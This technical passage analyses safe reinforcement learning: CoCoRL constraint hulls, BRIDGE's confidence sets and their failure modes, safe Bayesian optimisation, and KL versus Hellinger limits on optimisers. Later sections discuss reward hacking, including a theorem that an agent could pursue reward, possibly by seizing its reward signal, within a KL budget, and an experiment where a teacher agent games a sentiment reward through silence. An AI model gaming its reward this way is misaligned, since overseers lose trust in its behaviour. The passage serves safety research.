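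Suppose three family members show the arm how to put a cup away. Ana averages 0.6 contacts and 0.1 spills per episode, Ben 0.1 contacts and 0.5 spills, and Cleo 0.1 of each. On a graph of contacts against spills, these are the corners of a triangle. The triangle and everything inside it form the *convex hull* of the three points, which contains all their weighted averages. CoCoRL allows a policy if its average features lie in the hull:

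| Contacts | Spills | Weighted average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% Ana, 25% Ben, 35% Cleo | Allowed |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | None | Excluded |
| 0 | 0 | None | Excluded |

The proof that every allowed policy is safe takes only a few lines. Assume that each cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights the agent doesn't know. A policy whose features are 40% Ana's, 25% Ben's and 35% Cleo's then has an expected cost of

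0.4 × Ana's cost + 0.25 × Ben's cost + 0.35 × Cleo's cost

All three costs are within the limit, so their average is too. The same is true for any number of costs, as long as the demonstrators are safe. They don't have to be good at the task.

The hull excludes a policy with no contacts and no spills because the agent doesn't know that contact is bad. For all it knows, the arm has to touch the shelf to put the cup down. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy outside the hull breaks some possible constraints that all the demonstrators obey, so without further information, no larger set is certain to be safe. If the agent knew that fewer contacts and spills are never worse, it could add every policy that has no more of either than some policy in the hull.

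### What the guarantee requires

The assumption that costs are weighted sums of the features matters a lot. In the warehouse, the policy that drives over the edge has a fall rate of 5%, while every demonstrator's is zero. The hull excludes this policy only if falls are among the features. Similarly, the Reacher features include average actions, which can't express a limit on harsh movements.

If the task has finitely many states and actions, the designer can avoid this problem by counting visits to every state-action pair, because any cost that adds up step by step is a weighted sum of those counts. But the harmless left corridor then has its own features, so if no demonstrator used it, the hull excludes it, just as the Hellinger distance does. If the only features are falls and collisions, the hull allows the left corridor as long as its collision rate is within the demonstrators' range.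 A short list of features therefore allows more useful policies but is more likely to miss a harm.

The choice of features also affects how much the agent can gain from learning the owner's preferences. If the owner's score is a weighted sum of the *same* features, it is highest at a corner of the hull, and each corner represents one demonstrator's behavior. The agent then only has to find out which demonstrator the owner prefers. A wider search helps if the preferences depend on other features, such as speed and smoothness. The arm could then look for the fastest and smoothest movement among all policies whose contacts and spills stay within the triangle.

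CoCoRL guarantees only per-policy safety, so single episodes can still exceed the limits. The agent also has to estimate the demonstrators' average features from a limited number of trajectories. Theorem 5 of Lindner and colleagues says that with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the estimated hull exceeds any limit by more than ε if the agent has at least

N > d log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − g))

trajectories from each demonstrator. Here d is the number of features, m the number of constraints, k the number of demonstrators and g the discount factor, by which costs count for less with each later step. For the three family members, with two constraints, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and g = 0.9, the formula gives about 4,800 trajectories per person.

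The proof omits a square in a standard inequality, so the true requirement could be higher. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, the usual form of the inequality gives a requirement of about 24,000.

An agent that can't accept any excess could use a *guaranteed hull*, which contains only points that are in the hull for every plausible value of the demonstrators' features. This hull is harder to compute in many dimensions, and it can be empty when there is little data.

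### Results in gridworlds and traffic

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL in 10 × 10 gridworlds with 20 goals and four constraints on how often the agent may visit certain squares. In 100 random worlds, it consistently returned safe policies, and with more demonstrations these approached the best safe policy. Its policies were still safe when the researchers moved the goals, or when they removed the random slips that had affected 20% of actions in the demonstrations.

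They compared it with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. None of these versions learned safe policies. A small example shows why a reward function may not be enough. Suppose an arm may use each of two shelves in at most half of its episodes, so the only safe policy is to choose between them with equal probability. A reward function that makes this policy optimal must value both shelves equally. But then always using the left shelf is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

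The other test used a simulated four-way intersection, with limits on speeding, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. CoCoRL learned from program-generated demonstrations of left and right turns, then drove straight ahead safely. It also stayed safe when the other drivers became more aggressive. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

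CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When its search found no policy in the hull, the car used a fallback policy of standing still before the intersection, which is safe but doesn't get it through.

These results depend on the safety limits, which allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps and speeding in up to 20%. Those limits would be too loose for a real car.

The tests also give little evidence about safety *during* learning. To find a policy in the hull, the driving agent tried randomly generated policies in the simulator, including unsafe ones. The final policy was safe, but a real car would have had to run the others first. Like BRIDGE's filter for robots, the agent would need a good dynamics model to work out a policy's features without running it.

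### How later work uses the idea

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that the same demonstrations can fit many constraints. Many methods therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains what people did. CoCoRL instead forbids everything that could be unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the cost and its limit from preferences instead of demonstrations.

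*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents MOCI, a method for finding squares that are off limits to everyone in small gridworlds. MOCI sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different preferences, then marks the squares that all groups seem to avoid. Over 50 runs, it found an average of 95.5% of the forbidden squares. About 13% of the squares it marked were harmless, and these tended to be squares no demonstrator had visited. Avoiding every marked square would therefore exclude some safe routes without guaranteeing that the remaining ones are safe.

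Transferring learned constraints to a new environment may also be harder than CoCoRL's tests suggest. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that such methods learn a "backward reachable tube", the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. This set depends on the environment's dynamics. A car ten metres from a wall may be able to stop on a dry road but not on ice, so a constraint learned on dry roads can be too lax on icy ones.

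*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), which shares two authors with CoCoRL, adapts the approach to language models. It describes a safe region, bounded by flat surfaces, in the space of a model's internal activations. Computing a convex hull is impractical with thousands of dimensions, so the method fits the surfaces to examples labelled "safe" or "unsafe". When the activations leave the region, the system moves them back before the model produces its next word.

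Across nine types of attack, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, but only from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. CoCoRL's proof no longer applies, because a region fitted to labelled examples can contain unsafe points.

### Two sets with opposite aims

BRIDGE's set should not leave out the best policy, while CoCoRL's should not let in an unsafe one. They therefore respond to data in opposite ways:

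| | BRIDGE's offline confidence set | CoCoRL's convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | One, assumed optimal | Several, assumed safe |
| With a single demonstrator | A ball around the clone | A single point in feature space |
| More data | More demonstrations shrink the set | More demonstrators enlarge the set |
| Too little data | May contain every policy | The guaranteed hull may be empty |
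| Harm that no feature records | Limits its frequency | No limit |

When BRIDGE's estimates are uncertain, it allows more policies. This makes sense for finding the best policy, but it gives the agent the least protection when uncertainty is highest. The guaranteed hull instead shrinks as uncertainty grows, and in the extreme case the agent can't try any policy.

An agent could also use only policies in both sets. Suppose BRIDGE's demonstrator is one of the people whose behaviour defines the hull. If the agent knows these people's average features exactly, the demonstrator's policy is certainly in the hull, and it is in the offline set with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent could then exclude the policy that drives off the ledge while keeping the demonstrator's, provided the features include the number of falls.

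## What happens when the model, the demonstrations or the radius are wrong?

BRIDGE's guarantees depend on assumptions about the demonstrations, the environment and the judge. If those assumptions fail, the offline confidence set may be so large that it excludes no policies, or it may shrink around the wrong policy. The second failure is worse because more demonstrations then make the agent more confident without making it more correct.

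### Too few demonstrations

StarMDP, the smallest task in Macuglia and colleagues' experiments, has five states, four actions and eight steps per episode. The table shows how large the offline set's radius would be in this task. Their paper doesn't report these numbers, which come from putting the task's values into the formulas. The calculation uses δ = 0.1 and assumes that γ_min, the probability of the demonstrator's rarest behaviour, is 0.05.

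| Demonstrations | Theorem 4.2 | Shorter proof without γ_min | Known dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in the experiment) | 1,607 | 75 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 4.7 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.36 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 200,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

A radius of 1 or more allows every policy, and the radius in Theorem 4.2 doesn't fall below 1 until the agent has about 172,000 demonstrations (nearly 1.4 million actions). Even with 200,000 demonstrations, it excludes only deterministic policies that depart from the clone in more than about 85% of episodes. The appendix derives a constant of 6 instead of the theorem's 4, and with that constant the radius at 200,000 demonstrations is still 1.17, so it excludes no policies.

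Most of the theorem's radius comes from uncertainty about the dynamics. If the agent already knows the dynamics, Lemma B.1 of the paper applies, and 111 demonstrations bring the radius below 1. By the counting argument for deterministic policies, again with γ_min at 0.05, about 180 demonstrations are enough to identify the demonstrator's action in every state it visits, so the data is much more informative than the theorem's radius suggests.

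The result also depends on γ_min, which the agent doesn't know. With 100,000 demonstrations, the radius is 1.04 for the most favourable value of γ_min and 5.9 if γ_min is 0.001. If the agent's guess is too high, the radius will be too small for the published proof to apply. This is probably harmless, because the shorter proof needs a smaller radius and doesn't use γ_min.

If the radius is above 1, the algorithm explores as if there were no demonstrations, and it gives no warning. The practical alternative is to set a smaller radius by hand, as in BRIDGE's experiments, but this gives up the guarantee.

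### A policy class that can't fit the demonstrator

Realisability requires the demonstrator's policy to be one of the candidates. Suppose the owner of the kitchen arm moves full cups slowly and empty cups fast, and half of the cups are full. The arm's state doesn't record how full the cup is, so no candidate can depend on it. The candidates are policies that move slowly with some whole-percentage probability in each of three states. If both speeds lead to each state equally often, the best-fitting candidate moves slowly with probability 50% in every state.

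This clone is dangerous because it moves the cup fast at least once in seven out of eight three-step episodes with a full cup, whereas the owner never does.

The distance between the two doesn't shrink with more data. The owner produces three slow movements with probability 1/2 and three fast ones with probability 1/2, while the clone produces each of these sequences with probability 1/8. The squared Hellinger distance is therefore

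1 − 2 × √(1/2 × 1/8) = 0.5

and the distance is 0.71. The radius, however, does shrink. There are 101³ candidate policies, or about a million. With known dynamics and δ = 0.1, the paper's general bound for a finite class gives a radius of 1.0 for 100 demonstrations and 0.32 for 1,000. After about 200, it falls below 0.71. From then on, a set that should contain the owner's behaviour with 90% probability almost never does.

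The general likelihood bound in the paper's appendix, Lemma C.2, allows for this problem. It adds a misspecification term to the squared distance:

2 log(1 + χ²)

Here χ² is the smallest chi-squared divergence, another measure of difference between distributions, from the demonstrator to any candidate. The term doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. In the example it is about 2.8, so the lemma correctly gives no guarantee. Theorem 4.2 omits the term because it assumes realisability.

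Longer episodes make the mismatch worse. With eight steps, the squared distance rises from 0.5 to 0.91 and the misspecification term from 2.8 to 9.7. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows more generally that the error of log-loss cloning can grow with episode length when the policy class is wrong. Foster and colleagues' finding that episode length doesn't matter applies when the class is right.

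A smaller mismatch only delays the failure. If 1% of the cups are full, the owner's distance from the clone is 0.14, and the owner's behaviour falls outside the radius after about 5,100 demonstrations. By then the clone moves slowly only 1% of the time, so it handles almost every full cup as if it were empty.

### States the demonstrator never visited

The dynamics model estimates a probability by dividing one count by another. If nobody has taken an action in a given state, both counts are zero and the estimate is undefined. In Gridworld, Macuglia and colleagues instead used a small neural network, which produces an estimate for every state and action, including those without data.

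One part of the guarantee still holds. The recordings can be used to estimate how often a candidate departs from the demonstrator, because they cover everything that happens before its first departure. If 8,000 of 100,000 recorded episodes reach a tilted cup while the arm still has to act, a candidate that moves fast only when the cup is tilted departs in 8% of episodes, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

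The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after a fast movement. The cup may end up on the floor, where the clone has no data because no recording shows what the arm should do. Resembling the clone therefore gives no protection for the rest of the episode.

This ignorance has a limited effect on learning. If the model is wrong about everything after the departure, the candidate's estimated score is off by at most 0.16WB, where W and B are the upper limits on the lengths of the weight and feature vectors. BRIDGE's bonus for an untried action adds at least 0.32WB in this case, so the agent won't discard the candidate because of the model's error. But the bonus works by encouraging the agent to try the candidate, and its size doesn't depend on how much damage a trial could cause.

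People may know what would happen without seeing the arm do it. *RENEW* (2026) uses human preferences to correct a learned dynamics model, whereas most preference learning uses them to learn a reward. This could help with a flying cup, which any adult can judge, but would probably help less with an industrial process whose failures nobody has seen.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the structure of the unknown dynamics. Its method assumes that a prior model is accurate to within a known error and that this accuracy is enough to certify at least one safe policy.

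### Flawed demonstrators and changed conditions

BRIDGE also assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Suppose the owner demonstrates a careful movement that scores 2.9, and the set leaves out a brisk one that scores 3.0. If nothing in the set beats the careful movement, the agent loses at least 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. This loss grows linearly with the number of rounds, so it eventually exceeds the square-root bound of Theorem 4.1.

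Demonstrations can also easily leave out the behaviour that matters most for safety, because emergencies are often rare. Suppose that a child reaches for the cup in one episode out of 1,000, and the owner always stops. There is a 90% chance that 100 demonstrations include no such episode. Without one, stopping and carrying on fit the data equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The two policies are 0.03 apart, and any realistic radius allows both.

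Conditions can also change after the recording. Suppose a slow movement tilted the cup 5% of the time during the demonstrations. The owner then buys taller cups, which tilt 20% of the time but reach the shelf as often as before. The policy that moves fast with a tilted cup now departs from the clone in 29% of three-step episodes. The old model predicts 8%, so the agent calculates a distance of 0.28 when the true distance is 0.54. With a radius of 0.38, it would wrongly keep the policy in the set.

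Pooling old and new data makes the agent's estimate slow to adjust. With 1,000 recorded slow movements and 100 new ones, 20 of which tilt the cup, the pooled estimate is only 6.4%. The estimate reaches 19% only after about 14,000 new movements. Meanwhile, the bonus shrinks as if all the data described the same cups. The recordings that should protect the agent therefore make it overconfident, and the more recordings there are, the longer the estimate takes to correct.

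A changed environment doesn't necessarily push the demonstrator's policy out of the set. If the clone copies that policy exactly, the distance between them is zero under every dynamics model. But the policy may no longer be safe, because the movements the owner used for the old cups may be wrong for the new ones.

### A judge who doesn't fit the choice model

Errors in modeling the judge don't affect the offline set, because BRIDGE computes it before collecting any preferences. They can only lead the agent to choose a worse policy from the set, and that policy may still be unsafe.

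A missing feature can distort the weights the agent learns for other features. Suppose the owner gives speed a weight of 1 and noise a weight of −2, but the agent has no feature for noise. If each unit of speed came with one unit of noise in everything the agent has tried, it learns a weight of 1 − 2 = −1 for speed. It will then rate a fast, quiet movement as bad, although the owner would like it.

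People may also choose in ways that no set of weights can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. If the owner makes each of these choices 80% of the time, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score and predicts a 50% chance of each choice. The agent would then treat the owner as indifferent, even though the owner has a clear preference in every pair.

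*RoDiF* (2026) also objects that Bradley-Terry models based on reward don't match how people choose. Suppose the arm earns a reward only when the cup reaches the shelf, and two short clips end before that. Both earn nothing, so the model gives them equal chances of being preferred, but most people would pick the clip in which the arm moves towards the shelf. *RoDiF* instead assumes that people judge how good each action is compared with the value of the state in which the arm takes it. BRIDGE compares whole episodes, which makes this less of a problem, although failed episodes can still tie.

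The formula that turns score differences into probabilities could also be wrong. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) warns that the resulting loss in performance may not be negligible, and develops a method for cases where the formula is unknown. If the judge picks the better option more than half of the time, repeating a comparison often enough still shows which is better. But this requires many more answers, and someone may have to watch a bad movement repeatedly.

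Disagreement between judges is another problem. If one family member picks the faster movement 90% of the time and another picks it 10% of the time, their pooled answers look like those of one person with no preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling comparisons doesn't recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends partly on how the designer sampled the comparisons and fitted the model. A robot arm serving this family might move at a medium speed that neither person likes, or at whichever speed the person who answered more often prefers.

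### Safe Bayesian optimisation has a similar problem

Safe Bayesian optimisation is an older approach to exploring within a safe set, and researchers have examined its assumptions more closely. It tunes a few numbers, such as the arm's speed and grip force, by trying settings and measuring a score. It must never try a setting whose score is below a safety threshold. A well-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe and adds another only if the measurements so far imply that it is safe.

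For example, suppose the arm's score at speed 0.5 is at least 8, the threshold is 5, and the score changes by at most 10 per unit of speed. Then every speed from 0.5 to 0.8 is safe. But if the score can really change by 20 per unit, it could be as low as 2 at speed 0.8.

SafeOpt gets lower limits such as the 8 from a statistical model, which gives an estimate plus or minus β times its uncertainty. SafeOpt assumes that the function lies in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A valid β requires an upper limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. If the assumed limit is too low, the model's uncertainty range can be too narrow, and the algorithm may call dangerous settings safe.

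Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of had replaced the valid formula for β with a rule of thumb. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with each of three choices:

| How the researchers set β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, assumed norm too low | 1,338 |
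| Valid formula, true norm | 0 |

The formula was supposed to keep violations to at most 1% of runs, or 100. It easily did so with the true norm, but nobody knows the true norm for a real machine. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed many mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to derive an upper limit on it from what engineers typically know. Choosing a very high limit doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm can get stuck at its starting point and it isn't clear what would count as "very high".

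*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure such algorithms are safe in practice while they depend on this limit. Later methods have relaxed other assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many kinds of measurement noise but still requires the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves that every iteration is safe with high probability, given its own assumptions and some safe initial settings.

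BRIDGE's radius plays a similar role to the norm in SafeOpt, but a designer who chooses a larger value as a precaution gets more protection from SafeOpt and less from BRIDGE.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, LoSBO, which depends only on upper limits on the function's slope and the measurement noise. If both limits are right, every setting it tries is safe with certainty. Engineers can reason about a slope more easily than about an RKHS norm, but the slope limit is still an assumption, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding one isn't trivial in practice.

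Another option is to estimate the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and uses a value near the highest of their norms. The estimate was too low for 2 of 200 artificial test functions. The paper also trains policies in simulators, changes the conditions, for instance by adding wind to a lunar landing task, and then adjusts the policies. The method improved the reward in all six tasks without a violation. SafeOpt often crashed the lander when given a low guess for the norm, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when given a high one.

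This method's guarantee assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution of real functions. They generated their 200 test functions with a recipe much like the one for the random functions, so the assumption was more likely to hold in that test. The results in the altered simulators, and on a real pendulum that completed 30 safe iterations, are stronger evidence that the method is useful, but they don't verify the assumption for a new machine.

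*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) instead estimates the norm by extrapolation. The smoothest function through a finite set of measurements has a norm no higher than that of the true function. As measurements become denser, this norm rises towards the true one at a rate that theory predicts, so one can extrapolate to the true norm.

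The estimates were very accurate in tests. Wenzel and colleagues write that the more cautious of the two algorithms always gave an upper limit on the true norm, but their results include one exception. For the function sin(2πx), one estimate is 4.49873 and the true norm is 4.49880. The other 15 estimates with a known true value are at least as high as that value to the precision given. Still, the exception shows that extrapolating from finitely many points does not guarantee an upper limit, as Wenzel and colleagues note.

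The method also needs a dense grid of noise-free measurements, all of which must be safe to take. This is realistic when a computer evaluates an existing controller to build a faster copy, which is the method's main application. But a real arm would have to try speeds across the whole range, including the dangerous ones, before the method could identify which were dangerous.

### Which errors can data reveal?

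Some errors are easy to detect. The clone that ignores how full the cup is mixes slow and fast movements in 75% of its episodes, while the owner never does, so comparing ten new recordings with ten simulated episodes would almost certainly reveal the error. The agent can also detect the change of cups easily if it compares new data with old before pooling them. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing 20 or more tilts in 100 movements would be less than one in a million. However, the agent detects the change only after about 20 cups have tilted.

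Judges' answers can also contradict the choice model. If the owner prefers A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, Bradley-Terry predicts 88% for A over C, and 100 answers could show whether that prediction is far off. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test for such misfits. BRIDGE would rarely collect suitable data, because it selects the most uncertain pair regardless of whether that helps complete all three comparisons among A, B and C.

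The same rule makes missing features hard to detect. A designer could find one by showing the owner two movements with identical features, such as a loud one and a quiet one, because a consistent preference between them would prove that a feature is missing. But BRIDGE's measure of uncertainty about the judge is zero for such a pair, so the agent has no reason to ask about it.

The owner's answers can suggest that the set is too small. If the owner keeps preferring faster movements and the best-rated policy is at the edge of the set, a better one may well be outside it. But the answers don't show whether trying policies outside the set is safe.

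Other errors can't be detected from the agent's data. Pooled answers from two people who disagree can be identical to those of one indifferent person, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify such hidden types of judge. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more options. Recording who gave each answer would also help in the family's case.

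No amount of recorded data can rule out a rare situation it doesn't contain. If 100,000 episodes never show a child reaching for the cup, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 episodes under the same conditions. That limit is reassuring if the harm is spilled water, but across a million kitchens with ten daily episodes each, it would still allow up to 300 injuries a day.

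## Can a strong optimiser do harm while staying within the limit?

A strong optimiser can do harm while staying within the limit, because a limit on the distance from a base policy always leaves some room for harmful behaviour. An agent that searches hard for reward will tend to find that behaviour if it scores well. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in language models, where the usual limit is on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. BRIDGE limits the Hellinger distance instead, which avoids one weakness of a KL limit but has weaknesses of its own, especially in long episodes.

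### How a KL limit works

When developers train a language model on preferences, they score its answers with a reward model fitted to people's choices. The reward model is most reliable for answers like the ones people have compared. A language model that maximises the score alone drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking. To limit it, developers often penalise divergence from a base policy, usually the model trained only to imitate.

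The KL divergence of a policy P from a policy Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) ln(P(τ)/Q(τ))

where the sum runs over all trajectories. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the *nat*. Suppose the base policy of the kitchen arm moves fast in 1% of episodes and a new policy does so in 50%, with no other difference. Then

KL(new‖base) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61

KL(base‖new) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.64

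KL is not a true distance, because its value depends on the order of the two policies. Developers usually limit KL(new‖base), which penalises new behaviour heavily. If the arm's base policy makes a movement in one episode in a million and the new policy makes it in 5% of episodes, KL(new‖base) is 0.49 but KL(base‖new) is only 0.05. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that KL(base‖new) stays small in such cases, however unlikely the movement was under the base policy.

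KL(new‖base) can stay small even when the new policy drops a behaviour of the base policy. For example, dropping a precaution that the base policy takes in 10% of episodes adds only 0.11 nats. In tests reported in *ARMOR* (2026), a stronger penalty on KL(new‖base) reduced that divergence drastically, while KL(base‖new) fell much more slowly.

If the base policy never moves fast, KL(new‖base) is infinite for any policy that sometimes does, so every finite limit rules such policies out. This also blocks improvements, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows: if the base policy never solves a problem, no policy with a finite KL divergence from it can. But language models normally give every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so few harmful answers are strictly impossible.

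A KL penalty can be too weak to keep a bad answer rare. The agent maximises the average reward minus β times KL(new‖base). The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a reward model scores one nonsensical answer 5 and all others 0, and the base policy produces the nonsensical answer 0.1% of the time. The best policy produces it 13% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.5.

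### A safe demonstrator and an unsafe imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, that the base policy only imitates the people the designer trusts, so a policy can be close to the base policy without being close to those people.

Suppose the owner never moves a full cup fast, but the imitation does so 1% of the time. KL(owner‖imitation) is only 0.01, so the imitation scores well on the usual training measure. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the owner. If the limit on divergence from the imitation is 1 nat, the agent could also raise the share of fast movements from 1% to 36%.

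More data would help with full cups, but it can't cover every new situation. Cohen and colleagues study a *Bayesian imitator*, which keeps many possible models of the demonstrator, gives more weight to those that predicted the recorded actions well, and averages their predictions. Suppose all the recorded cups are white. One model predicts that the owner always moves slowly. Another predicts that the owner moves slowly until the first blue cup appears, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the recordings equally well, so the imitator can give the first more weight only because it is simpler.

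Their theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator that considers every computable model. A model whose shortest program is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L). The proof has four steps:

1. For every model, there is a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event E, then pursues a given reward almost optimally.
2. The twin's program needs only a fixed number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward function, the target level of reward and the switch. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
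3. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so no data can change this ratio.
4. When E happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on pursuing the reward. An agent can switch to that behaviour for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most Δ ln 2 nats.

If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the new behaviour a probability of about one in a million, and the agent could adopt it permanently using 14 nats. The published theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it. With natural logarithms, this makes the stated limit about twice as high as necessary, but still valid.

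The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound. With more data, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the next one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows extraordinarily slowly. The agent can also imitate the base policy until a suitable event occurs, and imitation uses none of its KL budget.

The theorem shows only that a nearly reward-maximising policy exists within the limit, not that such a policy is harmful or that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reward is imperfect in a way that makes near-maximal reward dangerous, for example because the agent could get it by taking control of its own reward signal. They also assume that the agent is clever enough to recognise this. The idealised imitator can't be computed.

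The size of Δ also matters. It includes the code for a planner, which Cohen and colleagues call small, but even a short planner probably takes hundreds of bits, so a limit of 10 or 20 nats over the agent's whole life might be tight enough. However, a language model that gets a new limit of 10 nats for every conversation could use hundreds of nats within a few dozen conversations.

### The silent teacher

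Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a chat, and the unmodified model, which was also the base policy, played the student. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The researchers built the agent so that its total KL divergence from the base policy over an episode of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

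The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty message from the teacher often led to an empty reply, which the classifier rated as neutral and rewarded with 0.5. Since empty messages are short, the agent could collect many such rewards in one episode. With a limit of 20 nats, it used much of that limit early on to establish the silence. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used little of what remained. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With a limit of 10 nats, it was only moderately successful at keeping the chat silent.

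GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Doubling the episode length while keeping the budget fixed left the share of empty messages about the same for the 10-nat agents and raised it for the 20-nat agents, so a lower divergence *per token* didn't make the behaviour more normal.

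A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to always do something that the base policy does in only one of e^10, or about 22,000, episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of the people who wrote the training text than from that of the model that imitates them.

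The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the whole theorem. The amplified behaviour was silence, which is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, and a teacher being rude isn't catastrophic.

### An imitator that rules things out

Their remedy is to replace the base policy with the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. Suppose three plausible models give the owner a 0%, 1% and 2% chance of moving a full cup fast. An ordinary imitator averages these and moves the cup fast about 1% of the time, a probability the agent can amplify. The cautious imitator assigns 0% to moving fast and 98% to moving slowly, and asks for help the remaining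 2% of the time.

If the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Since the base probability is in the denominator of the KL formula, a policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Any limit on divergence from the imitator therefore also holds for divergence from the demonstrator, and the policy cannot do anything the demonstrator would never do.

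However, the agent sometimes can't act. If the plausible models disagree completely, every action gets a probability of zero, so a person has to be available to help. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. An ensemble of ordinary models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because all its members could fail to account for the same possibility.

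### Does the argument apply to a Hellinger ball?

The Hellinger distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so a policy close to an accurate clone of the demonstrator is also close to the demonstrator. If the clone is 0.02 from the demonstrator and a policy is 0.3 from the clone, the policy is at most 0.32 from the demonstrator. By the event-probability bound, at most 19% of the policy's episodes can then contain an accident that the demonstrator never causes, compared with 17% if the clone were perfect. Errors in the dynamics model would add to this.

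A Hellinger limit also makes it much harder for a policy to adopt a rare behaviour permanently. If the clone shows a behaviour in a share q of episodes, a policy that shows it in every episode and otherwise acts like the clone is at a squared distance of 1 − √q from the clone. A radius of 0.3 allows this only if q is at least 83%. If the base model were silent in one in 22,000 episodes, the silent teacher would be at a distance of about 0.997.

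But a KL limit rules out any behaviour that the clone never shows, while a Hellinger ball of radius 0.3 allows it in up to 17% of episodes. Cohen and colleagues make a related objection to limiting total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event. Under such a limit, the agent's best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the base policy copies the demonstrator perfectly. Hellinger distance has a similar weakness, because any policy within r² of the clone in total variation is also within r in Hellinger distance.

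The triangle inequality also helps only if the clone is accurate in the situations the agent will meet. BRIDGE assumes that every episode is drawn independently from the same conditions, so something absent from 100,000 recordings is probably rare in future episodes. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns a single long run, in which something new, such as the first blue cup, may appear at any time and change everything afterwards.

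### Long episodes use up the distance

The Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, and in long episodes even small differences bring it close to that limit. Take two deterministic policies with a 1% chance at every step of reaching a state where they choose different actions. The squared distance is the probability that this happens at least once:

10 steps: D² = 1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096, so D = 0.31

500 steps: D² = 1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993, so D = 0.997

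The table shows the distance for other rates:

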